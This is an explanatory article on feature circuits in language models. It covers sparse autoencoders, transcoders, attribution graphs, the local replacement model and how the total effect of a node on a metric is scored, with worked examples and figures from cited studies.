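# Feature circuits in language models: total effects, direct effects and pruning

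## What a feature circuit is and what it is built from

A feature circuit is a graph that explains how a language model produces a particular output. Its nodes are features, which are small pieces of the model's internal activity. Ideally, each feature stands for a concept that a person can name, such as "plural noun" or "accounting". The edges show which features raise or lower which others, and by how much. The graph runs from the prompt to the scores the model assigns to possible next words. Research on feature circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to find out what a neural network computes by studying its internals as well as its outputs.

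Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, traced one such circuit in Qwen-3 14B, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters. The prompt gives a sample sentence about a biologist and then breaks off after "Someone who handles financial records is". The model continues with "an", which is correct only because the next word will be "accountant", a word the model has not yet produced. In the circuit, features for accountants and accounting are active at the last word of the prompt. They activate features that promote the word "accountant" itself, including a group for the fragment "acc". Those activate features that promote the articles "a" and "an", and the circuit ends at the score of "an". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the upcoming noun, models that had been getting the article right did worse on prompts that call for "an", so these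 features contribute to the choice of article.

In the drawing of this circuit, each box stands for several features with similar meanings, and each arrow means that the source increases the target's activation. Readers need to know a little about the underlying network to interpret the drawing properly.

### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

Qwen-3 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and starts with one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, the token's embedding. The length of the vector, $d_{\text{model}}$, stays the same all the way up the network. Every layer changes the vector at each position only by adding something to it. In slightly simplified notation, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps of layer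 $l$ as

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{l} = x^{l} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{l,h}, \qquad x^{l+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_{\text{mid}}^{l}).$$

First the attention heads $h$ add their outputs, then a block called the MLP adds its own. (In the Pythia models, a family of small research models that turns up often in this literature, the two blocks work side by side and the MLP receives $x^{l}$.)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Circuit analysis relies on this fact more than on any other, because it means a late component's input can be separated into the specific contribution of each earlier component.

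Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one token position to another. A head's output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The attention pattern $A_{ij}$ determines how much position $i$ draws on position $j$, and the matrix $W_O W_V$ determines what the head copies from there. Elhage and colleagues point out that these are separate operations. The pattern depends nonlinearly on the residual stream, but for a given pattern the head is a linear map. This matters for the accountant circuit, which is an attribution graph, the type of feature circuit that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing* for explaining a single prompt. An attribution graph takes the attention patterns from the actual run as given, so it shows what information arrived from which earlier word, but not why the head attended to that word.

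The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions. MLPs have always been difficult for circuit analysis. Elhage and colleagues devoted most of their 2021 study to attention-only toy transformers, and called the omission of MLPs a major weakness of the work.

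After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector at the last position with a stored "unembedding" vector $u_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The result, $u_v \cdot x_{\text{final}}$, is the token's logit, or raw score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, provided we treat the scaling factor in the normalisation step as a constant. Anything added to the residual stream therefore raises or lowers each token's logit by a definite amount. Even a token's embedding affects the logits directly, without passing through any layer. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", whose embedding helps to predict "Obama" in this way.

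### Why the nodes are usually not neurons

A network already comes divided into neurons, but they are often hard to interpret as nodes in a circuit because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older vision model, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. An arrow from the language model's neuron to the logit of "an" might be accurate and still explain nothing to a reader.

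A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen in a very small network. They made up artificial features $x$, each of them zero most of the time, squeezed them into fewer dimensions with $h = Wx$, and trained the network to recover them as

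$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b),$$

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on how often the features were active. If they were active all the time, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the other three. Once they became rare, it began to store extra features as directions that were not at right angles to each other, at first in pairs pointing opposite ways. The price is interference, because one active feature now looks like slight activity in others. But rare features seldom collide, and the ReLU clips off much of the small noise. A version without the ReLU never did this and always kept just as many features as it had dimensions.

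Language models are plausibly in the same position, since the world contains a great many concepts and any given sentence involves only a few of them. The experiment shows that superposition is possible, but it does not measure how much of it a real model contains. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. The case against neurons is also unsettled, since Hanna and Ameisen mention recent work suggesting that circuit tracing may be possible with neurons alone.

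### Sparse autoencoders

If a concept is a direction spread over many neurons, studying it requires a way to find that direction. Two groups did this for language models at about the same time with a tool called a sparse autoencoder (SAE): Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken's group worked on a one-layer transformer. They decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's own summary, *Towards monosemanticity*.

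An SAE is a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, state the decomposition like this:

$$x = \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector from the model, and each $v_i$ is a fixed unit vector giving the direction of feature $i$. The feature's activation $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly it is present on this input, and is zero for most features. The vector $b$ is a constant bias, and the error $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the features don't capture. An encoder computes the activations as $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_E(x - b) + b_E)$. The training loss has one term that penalises the squared size of the error and another that penalises the sum of the activations, so that the SAE uses few features at a time.

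Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, at the output of every attention block, the output of every MLP and the residual stream after every layer. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions. The SAEs' reconstruction errors still accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations, which is too much to ignore.

The equation above is exact because the error is defined as whatever the features leave out. Replacing $x$ with the right-hand side in the middle of the model's computation therefore leaves the output unchanged. The computation now contains the separate quantities $f_i$ and $\varepsilon$, so a researcher can change one of them and observe the effect. In this sense, features become parts of the model. The error also becomes a node, although nobody can label it.

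### Transcoders

A transcoder looks almost the same on paper:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

A transcoder takes the input $x$ of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues train it to minimise $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|z(x)\|_1$, where the second term keeps the number of active features small and $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Each feature's encoder vector, its row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines what activates it, and its decoder vector, its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what it adds to the residual stream when active.

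An SAE describes the model's state at one place, while a transcoder describes a step of the computation. Dunefsky and colleagues explain why this matters with an example about surnames. Suppose an SAE feature before an MLP represents Polish surnames, and on one prompt it helps activate an SAE feature after the MLP. The connection between the two runs through a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. From an experiment on that prompt, you can't tell whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether there are prompts where the Polish feature is active and the later one isn't. A transcoder feature takes its input before the MLP and delivers its output after it, so it bridges the nonlinearity. At a single token position, the direct connection between two transcoder features is therefore the first feature's activation times a fixed number that depends only on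 weights. All of this is true of the transcoder, but it applies to the model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the MLP well.

Hanna and Ameisen used one transcoder for each layer of Qwen-3, with 163,840 features apiece. Ameisen and colleagues had preferred a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer but contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is then a sum over all features up to that point:

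$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. They report that this makes the circuits much simpler, though it costs more to train. Their largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, they went up to 30 million. How good an imitation is it? With the largest one in place of the MLPs, the 18-layer model still gave the same top next token on half of the test prompts. These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the easy cases were already out. Half is impressive for a replacement of every MLP in the network, but it also means that nobody can simply study the replacement and forget the original. Attribution graphs therefore carry error nodes as well, which make up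 the difference between the MLP's true output and the reconstruction.

### How a feature gets its name

Neither kind of training produces labels, so a person or another model has to label each feature afterwards. They usually look at the texts on which the feature is most active and the tokens whose logits its decoder vector raises or lowers most. For features in early layers, they can also use a method that Dunefsky and colleagues call de-embedding, which multiplies the feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to find which tokens would activate the feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top results were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature has to do with eastern European surnames.

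Other features are harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both for layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They shuffled the features and judged each one from the texts that activated it most, without knowing which dictionary it came from. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The difference is too small to mean much with samples of this size, and the researchers did the judging themselves. For someone reading a circuit, it may matter more that around a fifth of the features sampled from each dictionary had no clear meaning. Labels such as "accountant" are interpretations, and some are much better supported than others.

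### Graphs, interventions and metrics

Once the features are defined, the model's run on a prompt can be represented as a directed acyclic graph. "Directed" means that each edge points from one quantity to another that depends on it. "Acyclic" means that following the edges never leads back to the start, because computation goes from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. In a feature circuit, the edges also have weights. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, had already treated a whole language model as a directed acyclic graph, with the input as the ancestor of every node and the output as the descendant of every node.

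The graph is supposed to be causal, and this is a stronger claim than it may sound. A common older method was to train a small classifier, a probe, to detect some property in the model's activations. As Vig and colleagues note, the probe may succeed on information that happens to be there and that the model never uses. To show that a node matters, one has to change it. The notation for such a change comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If $m(x)$ is some number that one gets from running the model on input $x$, then

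$$m(x \mid \text{do}(a = a'))$$

is the same number when one runs the model on $x$, overwrites node $a$ with the value $a'$ as soon as the computation reaches it, and lets everything downstream respond.

The number $m$ is the metric, and a circuit is always an explanation of some metric. Marks and colleagues use the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers" with the metric

$$m(x) = \log P(\text{are} \mid x) - \log P(\text{is} \mid x).$$

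A natural choice for $a'$ is the node's value on the other sentence. If a feature for plural nouns is weak on "The teacher" and strong on "The teachers", setting it to its plural value while the model processes the singular sentence shows how much the feature affects the choice of verb. When there is no second sentence, Marks and colleagues set the node to zero. A task, in this case subject-verb agreement, consists of many such sentence pairs and a metric.

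The metric determines what the circuit explains. When the metric is a difference between two verbs, anything that raises both equally cancels out, so features that only signal that a verb comes next drop out of the circuit. The accountant circuit instead explains the logit of "an" relative to the average logit over the vocabulary. Hanna and Ameisen found that only a modest share of the influence in these graphs ran through the features for the planned noun. They think much of the rest comes from nodes that detect the need for an article and promote both "a" and "an", which explains little about why the model predicts one rather than the other.

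### Where the idea comes from

The causal concepts behind feature circuits come from medicine and statistics. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. The drug's total effect includes any effect of the aspirin. Its direct effect is what it would do if patients took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. To find the indirect effect, one would withhold the drug and give patients the aspirin they would have taken with it. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) recounts that James Robins and Sander Greenland defined "pure" direct and indirect effects in 1992, and that Pearl later renamed them "natural" effects. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so estimating these effects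 takes strong assumptions, and they remain controversial in health research.

You can run a language model twice, changing a word in the input the second time. Vig and colleagues did this in 2020, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators, like the aspirin. In their example, after "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she". When "man" replaces "nurse", "he" becomes about 13 times as likely as "she". They then measured how much of such a change passes through each component. On a related set of sentences about pronouns, changing ten of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them together. This suggested that a small part of a network might explain a particular behaviour.

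The word "circuit" came from work on vision models, where researchers had traced connections between individual neurons. The first circuits in language models consisted of attention heads and whole MLPs. The project page for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) credits one such circuit to Kevin Wang and others, who in 2023 identified a subset of components that GPT-2 small uses to pick out the indirect object of a sentence. But a head or an MLP does many unrelated jobs, so a graph of these components shows where something happens more clearly than what is happening.

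Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE features instead of attention heads in early 2024 (published at a conference in 2025). Dunefsky and colleagues built circuits from transcoder features a few months later, and in March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues extended that approach to cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs. Diagrams from the two lines of work look alike, but their edge weights measure different things. In a Marks-style circuit, an edge's weight estimates how much the metric changes because of what passes along that edge. In an attribution graph, the weight of an edge into a feature is the amount the source adds to that feature's input, whether or not any of it reaches the output.

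## Building the graph from inputs through features to logits

Researchers train SAEs and transcoders on the activations of an already trained language model. At first, their features only describe what happens inside the model and are not part of its computation. The first step in building a graph is therefore to rewrite that computation so that it includes the features. Marks and colleagues do this with SAEs and let the rest of the model respond as usual, while Ameisen and colleagues use transcoders and also hold some parts of the model fixed.

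### Putting SAE features into the forward pass

Marks and colleagues use 19 SAEs for the six-layer model Pythia-70M: one for the token embeddings and three for each layer. While the model processes an input, they replace the activation vector $x$ at each of these 19 places with its decomposition into features and error. This doesn't change any of the values the model computes, but it does change the record that PyTorch, the software that runs the model, keeps of which quantities went into which others. PyTorch works backwards through this record from the metric to find its derivative with respect to every earlier quantity. Because the record now contains each $f_i$ and the error $\varepsilon$ separately, instead of only $x$, PyTorch finds a derivative for each of them. The practical estimates of the features' effects rely on these derivatives, since there are far too many features to overwrite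 one at a time.

The obvious way to program this fails. The SAE computes a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the error is whatever remains, $x - \hat{x}$. If $x^u$ is the vector as it arrives from upstream and $x^d$ is the vector that continues downstream, then

$$x^d = \hat{x} + (x^u - \hat{x}).$$

Suppose $f_i$ goes up a little. The reconstruction moves in the direction $v_i$, the error moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, and $x^d$ stays where it was. The derivative of the metric with respect to every feature is therefore exactly zero. To get round this, Marks and colleagues apply a stop-gradient to the error, which means that PyTorch treats it as a constant when it works backwards:

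$$x^d = \hat{x} + \text{stopgrad}(x^u - \hat{x}).$$

The error keeps its value but no longer cancels the change. The derivative of the metric $m$ with respect to $f_i$ is now $\nabla_x m \cdot v_i$, the rate at which $m$ changes as $x$ moves in the feature's direction.

This repair causes a new problem further upstream. With the error constant, the only route from $x^u$ to $x^d$ runs through the SAE's encoder and decoder. If an earlier layer affects the output through the part of $x$ that the SAE misses, the derivatives no longer include that effect, and the same loss occurs at every SAE along the way. Marks and colleagues therefore override the backward calculation at this point and copy the gradient straight across:

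$$\nabla_{x^u} m \leftarrow \nabla_{x^d} m.$$

They call this a pass-through gradient. It restores the exact derivatives, because $x^u$ and $x^d$ are the same vector and the original model has nothing between them. They note that one could also run the unmodified model and compute the feature derivatives by hand with the chain rule. The added steps are only used to track derivatives and don't change what the model computes.

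The graph needs the error terms. When Marks and colleagues replaced the residual stream after a single layer with the SAE's reconstruction alone, the model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. Each error node represents a whole vector at one place in the model and one token position, while a feature node represents a single number.

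A feature circuit usually describes a task, so it has to combine many inputs. If all the sentences follow one template, such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues treat a feature at each word position as a separate node and average that node's effect across the sentences. For text without a common template, they add up a feature's effects over all positions and then average over the examples. Each feature then appears only once, and the graph no longer shows where in the text it was active.

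### Replacing the MLPs for one prompt

A more ambitious plan is to replace the MLPs with transcoders and study the resulting network, which Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. Its outputs often differ from the original model's, partly because errors build up from layer to layer. The transcoders were trained on activations from the original model, but in the replacement model, a transcoder in a late layer receives input that earlier transcoders have already distorted.

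For circuit tracing they use a *local replacement model* instead, which they build anew for every prompt. Hanna and Ameisen describe the construction for per-layer transcoders. It comes down to three steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and keep the output of every MLP, the attention pattern of every head and the denominator of every normalisation step.
2. Put a transcoder in place of each MLP. At every layer and token position, add a fixed error vector equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's reconstruction.
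3. Treat the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators as constants.

The denominators come from a step before each block in which the model divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its magnitude, so that the block receives inputs of a similar size. This step is nonlinear because the divisor depends on the vector.

On this prompt, every activation and every logit of the local replacement model now equals the original's. Step 2 guarantees this match however bad the transcoders are, so it is not evidence that they are good. The match would hold even if no transcoder feature ever became active, and the graph would then run from embeddings and errors to the logits with no features in between.

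A better sign of quality is the size of the error vectors, which are a substantial part of these graphs. The largest dictionaries that Ameisen and colleagues trained had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% on their 18-layer research model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base that left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, averaged over the layers.

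Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and is less accurate elsewhere. On a different prompt, the stored errors, attention patterns and denominators would be wrong. Even on the same prompt, the replacement model may respond differently from the original to a change in a feature, so researchers have to test this separately.

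### Why a feature's input becomes a sum

The purpose of fixing so much is to make the connections between features linear. For a feature $t$ at some layer and token position, the preactivation $h_t$ is the encoder's output before the activation function. It equals the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the input to the MLP, plus any bias.

- The input to the MLP is the residual stream vector divided by its denominator. The denominator is now a constant, so this step is linear.
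- The residual stream vector is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier attention heads and MLPs.
- Each MLP output is now a sum of decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus the error vector.
- Each attention output is linear in the residual stream vectors from this and earlier positions, because the attention pattern is also constant now. Those vectors come from a lower layer and break down in the same way.

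Repeating these steps leads all the way back to the embeddings. What remains is

$$h_t = \sum_{s} a_s\, w_{s\to t} + \sum_{r} c_{r\to t} + k_t.$$

The first sum runs over earlier features. Here $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ depends only on the model and transcoder weights and on the quantities fixed for this prompt. The second sum contains the contributions of the embeddings and error vectors. The constant $k_t$ contains any bias terms.

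Suppose, with invented numbers, that an embedding contributes 0.5 to a preactivation, an error vector contributes −0.3, and a single earlier feature with activation 2 and weight 0.6 contributes 1.2. The preactivation is their sum, 1.4. If the earlier feature's activation drops from 2 to 1 and the other nodes keep their values, the preactivation falls by 0.6, to 0.8. Because these connections are linear, the weight gives the exact effect of even a large change, without estimating a slope.

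The feature still applies its own activation function to this sum. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which, unlike ReLU, also sets positive values to zero if they are below a learned threshold. As they note, only the preactivation is therefore linear in the earlier nodes. These activation functions are the only nonlinearities left in the local replacement model.

The SAE construction doesn't have this property, because the original MLPs stay in place and the attention patterns can still change. A derivative therefore describes the connection between two features accurately only for small changes. The SAE graph gives approximate values for the original model, including its attention, whereas the attribution graph gives exact values for a model whose attention patterns are fixed. Neither graph is better on every prompt, and the choice depends largely on whether the computation of interest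 is in where the model attends.

### The nodes and their edges

An attribution graph has four types of node.

| Node | What it stands for | How many | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | The starting vector of one token of the prompt | One per token | No | Yes |
| Feature | One transcoder feature at one token position | One for every active feature at each position | Yes | Yes |
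| Error | The part of one MLP output that the features miss | One per layer and token position | No | Yes |
| Logit | The score of one possible next token | Usually a few | Yes | No |

A feature that is active at three positions gives three nodes. Inactive features get none, because an activation of zero adds nothing to any later sum. This keeps the graph much smaller than the dictionary. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, an average of 88 features are active per token. A prompt of 20 tokens would give 20 embedding nodes, roughly 1,760 feature nodes and 340 error nodes, one per token for each of the 17 layers that have an MLP. A feature can receive an edge from any node in an earlier layer at the same or an earlier position. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce millions of edges.

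Error nodes have no incoming edges because step 2 of the construction inserts each error as a fixed vector. In the original model, the error (the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder misses) depends on earlier computation, but the graph omits this dependence. A path traced back from a logit therefore ends if it reaches an error node.

In SAE circuits, by contrast, error nodes can have incoming as well as outgoing edges, because Marks and colleagues also compute how earlier nodes affect an error vector. A reader can follow a path through such a node without knowing what it represents. The graph also has different endpoints, with features from the SAE for the embeddings at the input and the metric itself at the output.

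### Choosing the logits and filling in the edges

An attribution graph includes only some of the model's logits, because the model scores every token in its vocabulary and nearly all of those tokens are irrelevant to any one prompt. Hanna and Ameisen add the most likely tokens until they cover 0.95 of the probability, up to a limit of 10. Usually they reach 0.95 before the limit. If a model gave "a" a probability of 0.70 and "an" 0.27, the graph would include those two logits. In their prompts about the verbs "is" and "are", the top logits were always one or both of those words.

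Zhuo and colleagues instead used only the most likely token when they scored their graphs. Hanna and Ameisen made their graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues released in 2025. The library also lets users pick particular logits or specify their own direction as the target, such as the difference between the logits of "an" and "a".

The program then works from the logits back towards the prompt. For each target node, one backward pass through the local replacement model gives the weights of all the edges into that node. The pass treats the activations of earlier features as constants, so the weights include only direct connections, not paths through other features. The compute needed for a complete graph is proportional to the number of active features.

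On longer prompts, processing every feature is wasteful because most are later discarded. Ameisen and colleagues instead start from the logits, estimate which features influence them most, and find the inputs to those features first, updating the estimates as the graph grows. Hanna and Ameisen stop at 7,500 feature nodes. With this limit, building a graph took a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for the one with 14 billion. The graph still needs heavy pruning before anyone can read it.

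### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

All of this works with either type of transcoder, but the resulting graphs have different shapes. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, and researchers can train the transcoder for each layer separately. In a cross-layer transcoder, features from many layers contribute to the same MLP output, so all the layers have to learn together. Ameisen and colleagues train theirs to minimise

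$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error for all the MLP outputs. The second penalises active features, where $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating feature $i$'s decoder vectors, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are hyperparameters. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty is roughly a measure of the number of active features.

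Cross-layer features make the paths through the graph shorter. Ameisen and colleagues show this with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". The average path length from the embeddings to the logits, weighted by influence, was 3.7 with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder, each with 10 million features in total. The per-layer graph contains a path of length 7 that consists entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the cross-layer graph, Copenhagen features in layer 1 replace this chain.

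A model might represent Copenhagen repeatedly because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, the residual stream vector grows through the layers in many models. Normalisation divides by the vector's size, so anything added early fades relative to the rest unless later layers amplify it. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for each round of amplification, but a single cross-layer feature can supply them all because it has a separate decoder vector for every later layer.

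The shorter path is easier to follow. It is also more robust, because a chain of seven features can't be traced back past a gap if the dictionary lacks even one of them. But the longer chain may be what happens in the model. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other up through the layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. If the original model also works this way, the cross-layer graph reaches the right answer by a mechanism the model doesn't use.

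Zhuo and colleagues give some evidence of how far cross-layer features can take over the work of later layers. Their dictionary has a fixed total of 360 active features per token for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, and training determines how many each layer gets. An even split would give each layer 10, but layer 16 averaged about 14 and the last layer fewer than one. They explain that features from earlier layers partly reconstruct the last layers' outputs. If a graph built from this dictionary lacked late features, we could therefore conclude little about how much the late MLPs do.

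Cross-layer transcoders still generally do better than per-layer ones on the usual measure, the replacement score, which is the share of the influence from prompt to output that avoids error nodes. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, 2025) compared many designs on GPT-2 and found this advantage even with the same number of parameters, though the per-layer results were not dramatically worse. The score doesn't resolve the worry about Copenhagen, because a path can avoid every error node and still differ from the path in the original model.

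The same group looked for ways to get the benefits with less compute. They tried adding a "skip connection" to per-layer transcoders, which is an extra linear map from the MLP's input to its predicted output. This reconstructed GPT-2's MLPs more accurately, but the graphs generally had lower replacement scores. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the skip connection passes on errors from earlier layers. They also trained a set of transcoders further to reduce the damage to the model's final predictions when all the transcoders were in place. The KL divergence from the original predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graphs' replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

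### Training costs and open tools

Building a graph takes little compute once the dictionary exists, so most of the compute goes into training. Cross-layer transcoders are hard to train because they have so many decoder parameters. A set of per-layer transcoders for a 36-layer model has 36 decoder matrices, while a cross-layer transcoder needs 666, one for every pair of a feature's layer and a layer it contributes to. For Qwen3-8B-Base, with 32,768 features per layer and 4,096 numbers in each decoder vector, the decoders have about 89 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the model itself.

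Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a dictionary of 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open model, would take about 210 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version with 5 million features, they estimated about 3,844 hours, or 20 days on a machine with eight such chips. They also found that cross-layer transcoders did at least as well as per-layer ones for the same amount of training compute, because cross-layer transcoders need fewer features to reach a given quality.

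More recent work has made cross-layer transcoders more practical to train. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open library for training them. A training run with the library on Llama-3.2-1B, using 65,536 features for each of the 16 layers and 300 million tokens of text, took 17 hours on eight H100s. Zhuo and colleagues trained on 3.2 billion tokens. Only 360 of their 1.2 million features are active on any token, so they skip the decoder vectors of the inactive ones. Together with a matching change in how they divide the work among 128 chips, this made each training step 2.9 times faster.

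Storing the activations is also difficult. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the activations of all layers of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters take up more than 130 terabytes for a billion tokens. Draye and colleagues compressed the activations for their run from about 20 terabytes to about 4. One reason to store so much is to shuffle the tokens before training, but the evidence on how much shuffling matters conflicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that results were significantly worse without it, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found that leaving it out made training less stable but made little difference to the final quality.

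Most people who want to trace a circuit don't need to train their own transcoders. *circuit-tracer* computes, prunes and displays attribution graphs using ready-made ones, and its main tutorial runs on a free online GPU. The website Neuronpedia offers the same method without any installation, and Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that users had made more than 7,000 graphs there. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has released a separate library called Attribute. Transcoders trained with CLT-Forge can be loaded into *circuit-tracer* to make the graphs. For the SAE version, Marks and colleagues published their code, data and autoencoders.

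The table shows the open transcoders that *circuit-tracer* lists, together with the one from Zhuo and colleagues:

| Model | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Yes | Yes, in two sizes |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B to 14B | 8B base model, from Zhuo and colleagues |
| Gemma-3 | 270M to 27B | None listed |
| GPT-OSS 20B | None listed | Yes |

The cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base is the newest of these, from November 2026. The cross-layer dictionaries in the table are all for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, except the one for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters. Anyone studying a larger open model will usually have to use per-layer transcoders and accept the longer chains.

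## The total effect of a node on the output

Even a short sentence activates thousands of SAE features, and most of them have little to do with the output a researcher wants to explain. Marks and colleagues therefore score every node before they draw a circuit. The score is the amount by which the metric changes when they overwrite the node and let everything downstream respond:

$$E(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

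Here $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the input the model is processing. The replacement value $a_{\text{patch}}$ usually comes from a second input, $x_{\text{patch}}$. Attribution graphs rank nodes by influence instead of this score. Influence is computed from the edge weights, so a node that ranks high in one kind of circuit may not rank high in the other.

### One pair of sentences, step by step

Suppose the clean input is "The teacher", the alternative input is "The teachers", and the metric is $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. To find the effect of a plural-noun feature, we first run the model on "The teachers" and record the feature's activation. We then run it on "The teacher" twice, once normally to get the baseline metric and once with the feature set to its recorded plural value. In this last run, later features, MLPs and attention patterns can all change in response to the new value.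 Earlier nodes and the other features at the same place keep the values they had for the singular input.

As an invented example, suppose the metric is −3.0 on "The teacher", where the model prefers "is", and 2.5 on "The teachers". Overwriting the feature on "The teacher" raises the metric to −1.8. The feature's effect is then −1.8 − (−3.0) = 1.2, compared with a change of 5.5 when the whole word changes. Since the metric is a difference of logarithms, an effect of 1.2 multiplies the odds of "are" against "is" by about 3.3.

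### Why the same number has two names

Marks and colleagues follow Pearl and Vig's group in calling this number the node's indirect effect, because they start from the input. Changing "teacher" to "teachers" affects the output by many routes, and the node is an intermediate step, like the aspirin in Pearl's example.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula but starts from the node, so the result is a total effect. This is made up of a direct effect, which goes straight from the node to the logits, and an indirect effect, which passes through later components. *AtP* therefore uses "indirect effect" for only part of the number, while the other paper uses it for the whole. "Total effect" is the clearer name for a node's score because it includes the direct part.

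The direct part is often zero because the model computes its logits from the last position. As Kramár and colleagues point out, a node at any earlier position can therefore affect the output only through later components. In "The athlete that the managers like", a feature at "athlete" may have a large total effect on the next verb, but all of that effect goes through attention.

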